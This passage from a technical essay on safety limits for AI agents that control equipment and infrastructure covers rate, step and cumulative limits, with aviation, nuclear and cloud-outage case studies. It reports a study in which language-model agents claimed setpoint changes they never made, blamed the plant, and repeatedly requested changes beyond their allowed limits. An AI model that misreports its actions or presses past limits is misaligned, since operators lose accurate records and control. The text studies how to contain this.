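The main criticism of hard bounds is that the mechanism enforcing them can cause harm. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 carrying 315 people from Singapore to Perth, was cruising at 37,000 feet. One of the three units that supply flight data began mixing short bursts of false values with correct ones. Two minutes later, the flight control computers reacted to a false angle of attack by pushing the nose down.

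The captain pulled back on his sidestick immediately, but for about 1.8 seconds it had no effect on the aircraft's pitch. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the aircraft lost 690 feet before he could begin climbing back. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less violently, and the sidestick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

The first drop threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seatbelt into the ceiling. The ATSB reported that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seatbelts fastened. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed about 50 minutes after the first drop.

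The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors precisely so that one faulty source could not mislead the computers. The ATSB reconstructed how the false value got through:

1. The software normally used the average of sensors 1 and 2, which was about 2.3 degrees.
2. When a spike made the value from sensor 1 differ too much from the median of the three, the software held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
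3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, it accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with the third sensor. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, happened to be present at that moment, and the average jumped to 26 degrees.
4. The computers treated this as an approaching stall. One protective function moved the elevators, the surfaces on the tail that control pitch, by four degrees, and another added six.

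The software would have rejected the faulty source for the rest of the flight if a spike had lasted longer than a second, but these spikes were too short.

Using the median throughout would have blocked the false value, but the median can also be wrong. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right of the fuselage. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong even when sensor 1 is correct.

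Another safeguard, a limit on how fast the software's angle-of-attack value could change, prolonged the error. The limit did not apply to the first value after the 1.2-second hold, so the software adopted the false value immediately but returned to the correct one slowly. In Airbus's simulation of the first drop, the spike lasted about 0.4 seconds after the hold ended, while the protections stayed active for about 1.8 seconds.

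Airbus's safety assessment, peer reviews and simulations in the early 1990s had not found the flaw. The company had assumed that the software could cope with any problem in a single data unit, but the ATSB found no sign that anyone had formally documented this assumption. The ATSB's lessons for designers include expecting patterns of false data that nobody has seen before and testing what happens when a system moves from one mode to another.

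After the accident, Airbus first gave crews a procedure for switching off the faulty unit. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 on 27 December 2008, the crew shut off the false air data within 28 seconds. Airbus then rewrote the software to remove the 1.2-second hold and reject any source whose values oscillate. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009. The data unit's manufacturer improved the unit's self-tests, although nobody established what had triggered the fault.

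The accident shows that limits on the protections themselves mattered. The protections could move the elevators only so far. Below 500 feet, the stall protection waited two seconds before acting, by which time the software would have rejected a source that was still giving false values. The accident doesn't show that the aircraft would be safer without protections. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. Its report doesn't estimate how many stalls the protections prevented in that time, so it can't be used to weigh their benefit against their harm.

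A filter on the tank needs similar limits. If the gauge falsely reads 120, the barrier condition requires the level to fall by two units a minute. A filter that controls the drain would then pour away good product, while one that can only close the inlet would just interrupt the filling. A falsely low reading is more dangerous. If the gauge sticks at 80, the filter keeps allowing the level to rise by two units a minute, and the tank can overflow ten minutes after the true level passes 80. Comparing the gauge with the measured flow into the tank would reveal both faults.

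### Servers, budgets and backups

The method also works for software, where the state might be a number of machines or a sum of money.

Suppose a website has 100 servers and needs 80 of them at its busiest hour. An agent installs updates by restarting servers, which takes each one out of service for ten minutes. Restarting one server is harmless, so it is on the agent's allow-list, but 30 restarts in the same minute would leave the site with fewer than the 80 it needs. If up to five servers might fail on their own during the restarts, the agent may have at most 15 restarting at once.

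The software must count each restart as soon as the agent orders it. If the monitoring page refreshes only once a minute, an agent could order 15 restarts, still see 100 healthy servers, and order another 15. The software has to allow for servers that are about to restart, just as a stopping-distance calculation has to allow for the distance a vehicle covers before its brakes act.

A barrier condition makes the agent take smaller steps as the system nears the minimum. If each batch may use at most half of the spare servers, the agent restarts seven, then four, then two, then one, unless the earlier ones come back. With ten minutes between batches, an update that breaks every server takes half an hour to use up the spares instead of a minute, which gives someone time to notice.

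Spending ceilings fail in the same way when bills arrive late. Say an agent may spend $1,000 on rented computers, and the bill lags three hours behind. If it runs 50 machines at $2 an hour each, it has already spent the full $1,000 when the bill shows $700. At a steady spending rate r, with B as the amount billed so far, the agent stays within the ceiling if

r ≤ (1,000 − B)/3.

This is the tank's rule with α equal to one third per hour. It allows $200 an hour when the bill shows $400, and $20 when it shows $940. If the agent spent faster in the last few hours than it does now, the rule underestimates the unbilled amount, so recording the cost when the agent orders a machine is better. The company also has to decide what happens at the ceiling, because refusing new machines is usually harmless but switching off running ones may stop a service customers depend on.

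State bounds can also prevent some disasters that are caused by a single action and that a rate limit misses. A company could require every production database to always have a copy that is less than a day old and that the agent cannot delete. Before any deletion, the software would check whether such a copy would remain. This check would have blocked the deletion at PocketOS, which removed the backups along with the database. But state bounds only protect the variables that someone thought to include. Requiring a minimum number of healthy servers, for example, does not ensure that the data on them still exists.

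Some AI safety researchers have tried to avoid the need for such a list by building restraint into the agent's objective. The agent loses points for side effects, which can be measured, for example, by how much its actions reduce what it could still achieve afterwards. This can discourage harm that nobody listed, but the agent will still cause harm when the reward exceeds the penalty. If an agent that maximises its score gains ten points for finishing a delivery early and loses three for each unit above the tank's limit, it will overfill the tank by up to three units to finish early. A larger penalty makes this rarer but may also make the agent refuse useful work. The penalty also affects only what the agent tries to do, so it doesn't protect against the agent misjudging the effect of a command. A hard bound limits the result in both cases, but only for the variables someone chose to measure,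 which is a reason to use penalties to supplement bounds rather than replace them.

### Language models in control loops

When a language model controls physical equipment, engineers cannot say in advance how large its errors will be. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys work on such models in networked control, physical systems and groups of agents. It recommends that the model act as a slow supervisor that adjusts goals and constraints, while a fast, certified controller keeps the equipment stable.

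They found that guarantees get weaker as the model moves closer to the equipment. Three of the systems they discuss illustrate this:

| System | What the language model does | What engineers can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| LLM4PLC | Writes controller code, which other software verifies before use | Proof before deployment |
| SayCan | Plans a robot's task from a set of skills, and a learned model checks which are feasible | Checks while the robot runs |
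| RT-2 | A model derived from a language model directly produces the robot's movements | Essentially nothing formal |

The survey's main finding is a "near-total absence" of mathematical stability analyses for systems with a language model in the loop. Du and Chan offer a template for such an analysis. If the rest of the loop can absorb bounded disturbances, and the model's error is bounded, then the system's deviation is bounded too. They present this as a design guide rather than a theorem, because each method they survey applies it under its own assumptions. They report that engineers generally can't yet establish the bound on the model's error that the template requires. A language model can be confident and wrong, so engineers can't infer its error rate from its stated probabilities. Exact methods for verifying neural networks don't scale to language models. In some systems, software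 checks the model's plan and sends it back with counterexamples, but these systems often run out of attempts before they find a valid plan.

The survey doesn't claim to be exhaustive, and a missing proof is not evidence that a system fails in use. But without a proof, confidence in these systems rests on tests. Many of those tests are run in simulation, which Du and Chan say often makes performance look better than it is.

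An enforcement layer can supply part of what the template lacks. Nobody can limit what setpoint a model requests for the heated tank, but software can ensure that the tank's controller never receives one outside 50 to 70 °C. The error in the setpoint that reaches the controller is then at most 20 °C, even if the model requests 600 °C. Du and Chan make the same point about safety filters, which limit the effect of a model's error whatever caused it. They find that the only arrangement with a real safety guarantee for groups of robots today uses a language model to propose the movements and a separate filter to prevent collisions. SwarmGPT, for example, uses a language model to choreograph drones and an optimisation program to correct their paths.

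The filter has to read the sensors itself just before each command goes out, because the model's information may be out of date. If a model takes two seconds to answer, a vehicle moving at 10 m/s travels 20 metres before the answer arrives.

Keeping each setpoint in range does not determine how the tank responds to a series of them. An agent that moves the setpoint from 50 to 70 °C and back every few minutes stays within the permitted range, but it can keep the tank from settling at the temperature the recipe needs. Du and Chan report that researchers have barely analysed the stability of systems that a language model switches between modes.

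## Limiting how fast an agent may change a physical process

An agent can keep every setpoint within its permitted range and still do damage by changing one too abruptly, too often or too far in one direction. Slow equipment makes this more likely, because the agent may act several times before it can see the effect of its first change. Designers can control the pace with a step limit, a rate limit, a cumulative limit and a waiting time.

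### What each limit stops

Suppose an agent sets the temperature of the air that a ventilation system blows into a room. It may choose any setpoint from 15 to 21 °C, and the current setpoint is 15 °C. Each of the invented limits below, used alone, prevents one kind of error but allows another.

| Limit | Error it stops | Error it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Step: 1 °C per change | The agent means to write 16 °C and writes 21 °C | A loop raises the setpoint by 1 °C every second |
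| Waiting time: 20 minutes between changes | The agent repeats a change because it has seen no effect yet | A single jump from 15 to 21 °C |
| Rate: 2 °C in any hour | Many small changes in quick succession | A rise of 1 °C an hour for six hours |
| Cumulative: 3 °C in a run | A slow drift in one direction | A jump of 3 °C at once |

With all four in force, the agent needs at least an hour to move the setpoint by 3 °C, and it can't move it any further.

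The designer also has to decide what the cumulative limit counts. Suppose the limit is 3 °C. If it counts distance from the starting value, an agent that swings the setpoint between 15 and 17 °C all night never reaches the limit. If it counts all movement in both directions, an agent that has raised the setpoint by 2 °C can lower it by only 1 °C. Counting distance from the start is usually safer, because the agent can always return to the starting value, and the rate limit can control the swinging.

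### Live runs in a Korean dry room

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) put all of these limits between language-model agents and a working plant. The plant, at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, supplies a test chamber with the very dry air that industrial dry rooms require. It uses commercial equipment, and several research groups work with it daily. Joo and Kim mainly studied what knowledge helps an agent run such a plant, but in 14 runs the agents changed setpoints on the live equipment.

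They could do so only through a safety layer, which checked each command in this order:

1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the step limit, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time?

If a command passed, the layer wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It logged every command, including those it rejected.

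The agent could change only one setpoint in each run. It knew its goal but not which setpoint it could use or what the limits were, so it had to learn both from refusals. In eight runs, the goal was to make the air leaving the chamber slightly less dry by raising its dew point from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C, using a humidity setpoint between 3 and 7 per cent. In the other six, the goal was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, give or take 0.3 °C, using a supply-air setpoint between 15 and 21 °C. Software prompted the agent every ten minutes to continue and restored the original setpoint at the end.

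The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs did so 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so in about an hour. Both failed runs started with a chamber that other users' experiments had left warmer than usual. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. In the other, the agent reached the cumulative limit and kept requesting more change, and five refusals in a row ended the run after 41 minutes.

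Of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer, it refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed: chilled water | 11 |
| Setpoint not allowed: drying rotor | 3 |
| Setpoint not allowed: fan | 1 |
| Over the cumulative limit | 9 |
| Over the step limit | 1 |

The requests for chilled water had a basis in the plant's own documentation, which advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air setpoint. Joo and Kim conclude that an agent will try every setpoint that its knowledge connects to its goal, so a better-informed agent may need an allow-list more.

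The refusals measure how often agents asked for more than they were allowed, not how often they would have caused damage. Some occurred because the agents were still discovering the rules. There were no runs without the safety layer for comparison, and 14 runs on one plant are too few to estimate how often an agent would make a serious error. Still, about two in five commands were outside the agents' limits, even though the agents were trying to do as they were told and nobody was attacking them.

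### Changes that agents reported but never made

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. During one temperature run, it issued no command for three hours and ten minutes but reported five changes. For four of them, it also gave values it claimed to have read back. It noticed twice that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it attributed this to the plant.

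Joo and Kim also had two language models check the agents' factual claims against the readings and tool outputs available at the time. In runs with GLM-5.2, the open-weight model used in most of the experiments, 24 to 68 per cent of the claims were unsupported. The figure was 4 to 19 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model that read the plant at every turn, but it attempted only the dew-point task. Putting current readings into each prompt and asking again whenever GLM-5.2 answered without using a tool seemed to help. In two runs with this change, 31 to 38 per cent of claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 per cent in similar runs without it, but those two runs were also shorter.

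An agent with a false record of its own changes can't keep to a rate limit by itself. If it wrongly believes it raised the setpoint an hour ago, it may wait for an effect that will never come, then conclude that the plant needs a larger change. It could also forget a change it made and repeat it. The safety layer therefore has to count steps and time from its own log and from the value it reads back. Operators should use the same log to find out what happened.

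### Why ten minutes is too soon to judge

In the dry room, the chamber eventually warms by about 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint. Joo and Kim give a time constant of about three hours. A time constant is the time a simple system takes to show 63 per cent of the effect of a change. If τ is the time constant, the share of the effect visible after a time t is

1 − e^(−t/τ).

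With τ at three hours, the effect of one change appears like this:

| Time since the change | Share of the effect visible |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5% |
| 30 minutes | 15% |
| 1 hour | 28% |
| 3 hours | 63% |
| 6 hours | 86% |
| 9 hours | 95% |

Ten minutes after an agent raises the setpoint by 1 °C, the chamber is about 0.01 °C warmer, too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations. If the agent checks then, it will probably conclude that its change did nothing.

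Suppose an agent with no limits has to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and it raises the setpoint by 1 °C every ten minutes until the thermometer shows the full increase. Each degree on the setpoint eventually warms the chamber by 0.2 °C, so raising it by 3 °C would have been enough. But the thermometer shows the 0.6 °C increase only after 110 minutes, and by then the agent has raised the setpoint by 11 °C. If it leaves the setpoint there, the chamber keeps warming until it is 2.2 °C above where it started, almost four times the intended rise. If the agent corrects the overshoot by lowering the setpoint in the same way, it will overshoot in the other direction.

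This model is rough. By the same figures, a 3 °C increase would take at least two hours to warm the chamber by 0.3 °C, the bottom of the target band. The four successful runs reached that point in about an hour. The chamber may respond faster at first than a single time constant suggests, or it may already have been warming. Even if the time constant were half as long, only about a tenth of the effect would be visible after ten minutes, so the agent would still overshoot.

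### Working out the limits

A designer can start with the cumulative limit, because it depends only on how much change the process can tolerate and how strongly it responds. If the chamber must not warm by more than 0.5 °C, and each degree of setpoint adds at most 0.2 °C, the cumulative limit is

0.5/0.2 = 2.5 °C.

The calculation should use the strongest likely response. The 3 °C limit in the Korean study caps the warming at 0.45 to 0.6 °C.

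That cap includes warming that happens after someone stops the agent, which the exposure formula leaves out. If an agent raises the setpoint by 3 °C and an operator revokes its access an hour later, the chamber may be only 0.17 °C warmer by then. Unless somebody restores the setpoint, the warming will continue to 0.6 °C, so more than two-thirds of it will come after the stop. A stop procedure for a slow process should therefore include restoring the setpoint, as the software did at the end of every run in the dry room.

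The designer then has to check that the agent can still do its job, this time using the weakest likely response. At 0.15 °C per degree of setpoint change, reaching the bottom of the target band takes a 2 °C change and reaching the middle takes 4 °C, so a 3 °C limit lets the agent reach the bottom but not the middle. This may explain some of the nine refusals, since an agent aiming for the middle would keep requesting more than the limit allows.

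The waiting time depends on how much of the effect the agent should see before it acts again. To see half of it, the agent has to wait about 0.7 time constants, or roughly two hours in this chamber. Seeing 80 per cent takes almost five hours. Either wait would be far too long for the dew point, which reached its band within 21 minutes, so each setpoint needs its own waiting time.

Combining long waits with small steps can make an agent almost useless. If the agent may move by 1 °C every two hours, it needs four hours to make a 3 °C change. When the response is well known, one larger step followed by a long wait is often better than several small ones. The step limit then has to be large enough to allow that step, so containing a bad value depends more on the cumulative limit.

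The hourly limit comes from the exposure formula. With a tolerable setpoint change of 2.5 °C, a step limit of 1 °C and an operator who checks every three hours, the agent may move the setpoint by

(2.5 − 1)/3 = 0.5 °C

an hour after its first step. It can then reach the cumulative limit only at about the time the operator next looks. Joo and Kim logged no refusals for the hourly limit or the waiting time. In a process this slow the cumulative limit is likely to matter most, because it still holds when nobody is watching.

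### The Boeing 737 MAX

Limiting the size of each action achieves little if the controller can repeat the action, starting each time from where the last one ended. This flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX's conventional flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, according to AIAA's *737 Max Cleared to Fly by FAA* (2020).

The House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX explains that the aircraft updated an old design, and that the changed aerodynamics made it more likely to pitch up in some conditions and risk a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

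In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees per activation. In March 2016, late in development, Boeing raised this limit to as much as 2.5 degrees at low speed. It then reviewed its hazard assessment and kept the rating at "major", which did not require the most rigorous failure analysis. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would correct each movement before the next.

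The Indonesian investigators of the first crash disagreed with Boeing's approach, finding that the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control of the aircraft" (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design*, 2019).

According to the FAA's (2020) summary of the aircraft's return to service, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount each time, regardless of its current position. The pilots could move it back with the electric trim switch, but if the sensor still gave a false high reading, MCAS made another nose-down movement five seconds after they released the switch. MCAS therefore had a step limit and a short waiting time, but no cumulative limit.

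On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain at first kept the aircraft under control by trimming the nose up after each time MCAS trimmed it down. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much trim he had been using. MCAS ran for eight seconds and moved the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, and later activations lowered it further. He pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the aircraft kept descending and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

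Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another false sensor reading. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* reports that the crew eventually could not overcome MCAS with either the control column or the electric trim.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column in less than two seconds, but he did not use the electric trim until the first activation had lasted ten seconds. The FAA later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

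Boeing made three main changes to MCAS itself:

- It compares both angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor can't activate it.
- It activates only once for each period of high angle of attack.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft's pitch.

The last change bases the cumulative limit on what the person in control can still counteract. A designer can apply the same principle to the heated tank by ensuring that the agent can never order more heat than the cooling system can remove.

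Boeing's 2016 decision also shows a risk of raising limits. An international review panel, quoted by the House Transportation Committee, found that the certification process dealt effectively with individual design changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. A company that loosens an agent's limits one at a time can make the same mistake, because a larger step may be safe with a long waiting time but dangerous with a short one.

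### Control rods in a nuclear reactor

US nuclear regulations require reactor control systems to have "limits on the potential amount and rate of reactivity increase", as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise Criterion 28 in Appendix A to Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Reactivity measures how far a chain reaction is from holding steady. At zero reactivity the power is constant, and above zero it grows. The limits must ensure that a reactivity accident neither damages the boundary that contains the pressurised coolant nor seriously impairs cooling of the core.

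Operators control reactivity partly with rods that absorb neutrons. Pulling a rod out raises reactivity, and the total increase from removing it is called the rod's "worth". Two accidents show why the rule needs both limits.

In an uncontrolled withdrawal, a fault makes the drive mechanism keep pulling control rods out of the reactor. The mechanism's speed limits how fast reactivity rises, which gives other protections time to act. Reactivity falls as the fuel heats up, which offsets part of the increase. The protection system can also shut the reactor down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews this accident for a reactor at startup or low power to confirm that the fuel stays within its design limits.

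In a rod ejection, a mechanical failure lets the coolant pressure shoot a rod out of the core. The speed of the drive mechanism no longer matters, and only the rod's worth limits the damage. In uranium-235 fuel, about 0.65 per cent of fission neutrons appear with a delay, which normally keeps power changes slow enough to control. Ejecting a rod worth one per cent from a steadily running reactor raises reactivity above that share and multiplies power in a fraction of a second, but a rod worth 0.4 per cent can't cause this on its own. NRC reviewers therefore examine both the maximum worth of the rods and the maximum rate of reactivity increase.

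A rate limit in software can stop an agent from opening a valve too quickly, but it does nothing if the valve breaks and opens fully. To limit the flow in that case, an engineer has to fit a smaller valve or a narrower pipe.

### When a rate limit causes oscillation

A rate limit slows corrections as well as errors. If a correction arrives late enough, it can push the system in the wrong direction and make the next correction larger.

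Some fast jets have oscillated when their control surfaces could not move as quickly as the pilot moved the stick. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation, although the aircraft contributes as much as the pilot. Two Swedish JAS 39 Gripen fighters crashed after such oscillations, a prototype while landing in 1989 and another aircraft during a display over Stockholm on 8 August 1993. *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993), by the Swedish accident investigation authority (SHK), covers the second crash. A prototype of the American YF-22 crashed in 1992 after a similar oscillation.

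An example with invented numbers shows how the delay arises. Suppose a pilot moves the stick back and forth once every two seconds, commanding a control surface to swing 20 degrees each way. The surface can move at only 30 degrees per second, so in the one second between extremes it travels 30 degrees. It therefore swings only 15 degrees each way and arrives about 0.23 seconds late. The pilot feels a weak response and doubles the command to 40 degrees. The surface still swings only 15 degrees each way, but the delay grows to 0.38 seconds.

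Engineers measure the delay in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. In the example, it grows from 41 degrees to 68. An unstable fighter's flight control system typically has a margin of about 45 degrees before it starts to oscillate, so the harder pull could use up that margin.

The delay can begin abruptly, because a rate limit has no effect until a command exceeds it. *A Brief Study of Conditionally Enabled Phase Compensated Rate Limiters* (2008) calls this onset "cliff-like" and proposes a limiter that compensates for the delay and stays inactive during normal flying. FlightGlobal reports that a later version of Saab's software for the Gripen used 11 filters to limit stick movements as the control surfaces approached their maximum speed, which removed the delay when the pilot rapidly changed direction.

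Rate limits may not be the only cause of pilot-induced oscillation. Mitchell, Kish and Seo point out in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that many of the aircraft involved seemed prone to oscillation before they reached the limit. Too few experiments had tested whether the limit causes the oscillation or makes an existing one worse. This difference matters little to a designer, because a limit that turns a mild oscillation into a crash is still dangerous.

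An agent can fall into the same pattern over hours. Suppose the tank agent may change its setpoint by 1 °C every half hour. Its target for the contents is 62 °C, but their temperature responds little at first, so the agent raises the setpoint from 60 to 66 °C over three hours. When the contents reach 62 °C, the agent needs two hours to bring the setpoint back down to 62 °C, and the tank keeps heating in the meantime. If the agent responds to the overshoot by lowering the setpoint well below 62 °C, raising it again will be just as slow.

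A longer waiting time reduces this problem because the agent would have seen the effect of the first increases before ordering the rest. The safety layer should also reject changes that exceed the limit rather than queue them. Otherwise, it would still be carrying out old increases after the agent had decided to lower the temperature. It should also report the setpoint actually in force, so that the agent's next correction starts from there.

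### Slow away from safety, fast towards it

Rate limits can also make an agent too slow in an emergency. If a reaction in the tank starts giving off heat while the setpoint is 66 °C, an agent limited to 1 °C every half hour needs eight hours to lower the setpoint to 50 °C.

The remedy is to limit only the changes that move the system away from its safe state. The agent could still raise the tank's setpoint by at most 1 °C every half hour, but it could lower the setpoint by any amount at any time. The barrier condition on the storage tank already works this way, restricting filling but never draining. Reactor operators likewise withdraw control rods slowly, but an emergency shutdown inserts them within seconds.

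Several details determine whether this works:

- Moves back towards the starting value should not count against the cumulative limit, or an agent that has used up its allowance could be unable to undo its own error.
- The fast route has to work when part of it fails. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Criterion 27 mention an "appropriate margin for stuck rods", so a reactor must remain coolable even if some rods don't go in.
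- "Fast" still has to be slow enough for the equipment. A glass-lined vessel, for example, can crack if it cools too quickly.

Leaving the safe direction unrestricted also lets a faulty agent easily stop production. If the tank agent wrongly drops the setpoint from 60 to 50 °C, raising it back takes five hours, and the agent could then immediately drop it again. A sensible rule is to let the agent make the fast move once and then hold the setpoint until a person releases it. The company still loses some production, but it learns of the problem after the first false alarm.

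The need to act fast in an emergency is a weaker objection to limiting an agent than to limiting a pilot, because the agent need not be the emergency system. A separate device can cut the heat when the tank gets too hot, and an operator can change the setpoint without going through the agent's limits. An agent that takes seconds to answer and sometimes reports changes it has not made would be a poor choice for handling emergencies anyway.

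### Processes with no safe direction

Some processes have no direction that is always safe. Lowering an aircraft's nose prevents a stall but is dangerous near the ground. MCAS treated nose-down as the safe direction, which would have been right if the sensor reading had been correct. In a power grid, generation has to match demand, so a sudden increase or cut in generation can cause a blackout. Cooling can also be unsafe, because colder water raises reactivity in most water-cooled reactors.

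If the safe state lies in the middle of the range, the rule can still allow fast moves towards it from both sides, as long as they stop at it. An agent controlling the temperature of a room that must stay near 20 °C could return the setpoint to 20 °C from 17 or 23 °C in one step, but would have to raise or lower it slowly from there.

When the safe direction depends on the state of the system, the safety layer needs a reliable measurement of that state before it allows a fast move. It should compare readings from at least two sensors that are independent of the agent's. If they disagree, holding the last setpoint is often the least bad option, but only if the process can tolerate it long enough for someone to investigate.

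A process that can't wait needs a fast, certified controller to run the equipment, with the agent as its slow supervisor, as Du and Chan recommend. On a power grid, for instance, automatic controls on the generators respond to changes in frequency within seconds, while an agent might adjust the planned output every half hour. If no such controller exists and nobody can react in time, the agent should only propose changes.

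## Limiting how fast an agent may change software, accounts and money

A heavy tank takes hours to respond to a wrong setpoint, which gives people time to correct it. Software can carry out a wrong command on thousands of machines within seconds, so designers have to build in a delay.

### Token buckets and windows

Programmers often set a rate limit with a token bucket. The bucket is a counter that holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens a minute until it is full. Each action uses one token, and the software refuses any action that arrives when the bucket is empty. In any period of T minutes, the agent can use the tokens already in the bucket, at most b, and those that arrive during the period, at most rT. It can therefore take at most

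b + rT

actions. This is the exposure formula again, with the size of the bucket as the burst. The agent that closes customer accounts, for example, would have a bucket of 20 tokens that refills at two a minute. After closing 20 accounts at once, it has to wait 30 seconds for each further closure, and the bucket needs ten quiet minutes to fill up again.

A simpler method is to count actions and reset the counter every hour. A quota of 120 an hour has the same average rate as the bucket. But the agent can close 120 accounts just before ten o'clock and another 120 just after, which is double the quota in less than a minute. A rolling window prevents this by always counting the last 60 minutes, but it still lets the agent close all 120 accounts in one second.

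| Method | Most closures in one minute | In 45 minutes | In eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter that resets on the hour | 240 | 240 | 1,080 |
| Rolling 60-minute window | 120 | 120 | 960 |
| Token bucket | 22 | 110 | 980 |

The bucket allows far fewer closures in a minute than the other two methods, but all three allow about a thousand overnight. If that is too many, the agent also needs a cumulative limit, such as 200 closures a day.

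The software should count attempts and not just successes, because an action can take effect even when it appears to fail. The minutes assistant gets a timeout error after every message, even though each one has been delivered. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, points out that an agent's loop is certain to end only if its counters keep rising towards a fixed limit. An agent that can resubmit the same plan without using up any allowance may never stop.

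### Counting effects instead of calls

A limit of ten database commands an hour hardly restricts an agent if one command can delete a million rows. Each action should therefore use one token for every record, server, dollar or other unit it changes.

The online shop's refund agent can pay refunds of up to $50 without asking. If the shop limits it to 20 refunds an hour, it can pay out up to $1,000 an hour. With a bucket of $400 that refills at $200 an hour, it can pay out at most $1,000 in three hours, whether it makes 20 refunds of $50 or 200 of $5. The shop can compare this maximum with the loss it can tolerate.

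The software has to measure the size of an action before the effect becomes permanent. The simplest way is to have the tool accept only a list of record numbers, up to a maximum length. If a command instead deletes every record that meets a condition, the tool can count the matches first and refuse when there are too many. The count may change before the deletion runs, so a safer tool deletes the records inside a transaction, which the database can still undo, and makes the deletion permanent only if the final count is within the allowance.

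Such a count can miss indirect effects. Deleting one customer may also delete all of that customer's orders, and editing one configuration file may change every server that reads it. When nobody can work out how much a command will change, the designer should assume the most it could change and require approval if that is too much.

A count is also a poor measure of harm unless the designer knows what remains. Removing five servers barely affects a group of 1,000 but shuts down a group of five. In their survey, Bilal and colleagues therefore suggest checking each action against its effect on the service. One condition caps the number of users an action may affect, and another protects the error budget, which is the amount of failure allowed over a period. A service with a target of working 99.9 per cent of the time has an error budget of about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If outages have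 already used 30 minutes and the company wants to keep ten in reserve, the agent may take only actions that would cause at most three minutes of downtime if they failed. Bilal and colleagues give these conditions as examples and do not claim that existing systems use them. The error-budget check also depends on someone estimating the downtime correctly.

### The Amazon S3 outage

On 28 February 2017, one mistyped command stopped Amazon's Simple Storage Service (S3) in its Northern Virginia region. According to the *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* by Amazon's cloud division, AWS, an authorised employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a system used for billing. At 9:37 a.m. the employee entered one input incorrectly, and the tool removed many more servers than intended.

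Those servers supported two other parts of S3, one that tracked where every stored object in the region was and one that allocated space for new objects. Both needed a full restart, and S3 could not serve requests until 12:26 p.m., when the first was partly working again. S3 returned to normal at 1:54 p.m., more than four hours after the command. Other Amazon services that relied on S3 also failed.

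A limit on the number of commands would not have helped, since there was only one. AWS concluded that its tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would leave any part of the system below its minimum capacity. It also began checking its other tools for similar safeguards.

An invented example shows why the tool needs both changes. A system has 1,000 servers and needs at least 700, and the tool removes ten a minute. If an operator means to remove 40 but types 400, the tool rejects the command because only 600 would be left. If the operator types 140, the minimum allows it, but the removal takes 14 minutes, so the operator can stop it when the count passes 40. Unlike the minimum, the slower pace helps only if someone is watching.

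After stopping the command, AWS still had to restart these parts of S3. It had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much that the restart took longer than expected. For the first two hours of the outage, AWS also could not update the status of individual services on its public status page, because the console for updating it depended on S3. An agent's operators would have a similar problem if the agent could disable their monitoring or the server that runs its off switch.

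AWS also divides its services into partitions called cells, which keep failures small and make recovery easier to test. A company could similarly give an agent access to only one cell at a time. Even a badly wrong command would then affect only that cell, as long as the cells do not depend on each other.

### Staged rollout

Some changes, such as security updates, eventually have to reach every server, so the designer can't cap the total number of servers changed. In a staged rollout, software applies the change to a small first group, often called the canary, then waits and continues only if nothing has gone wrong.

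For example, an agent might update 1,000 servers in four stages:

| Minutes after the start | Share updated | Servers reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 30 | 5% | 50 |
| 60 | 25% | 250 |
| 90 | 100% | 1,000 |

If the software stops the rollout as soon as a fault becomes visible, a fault that is visible after 20 minutes reaches ten servers, one that takes 45 minutes reaches 50, and one that takes two hours reaches all 1,000.

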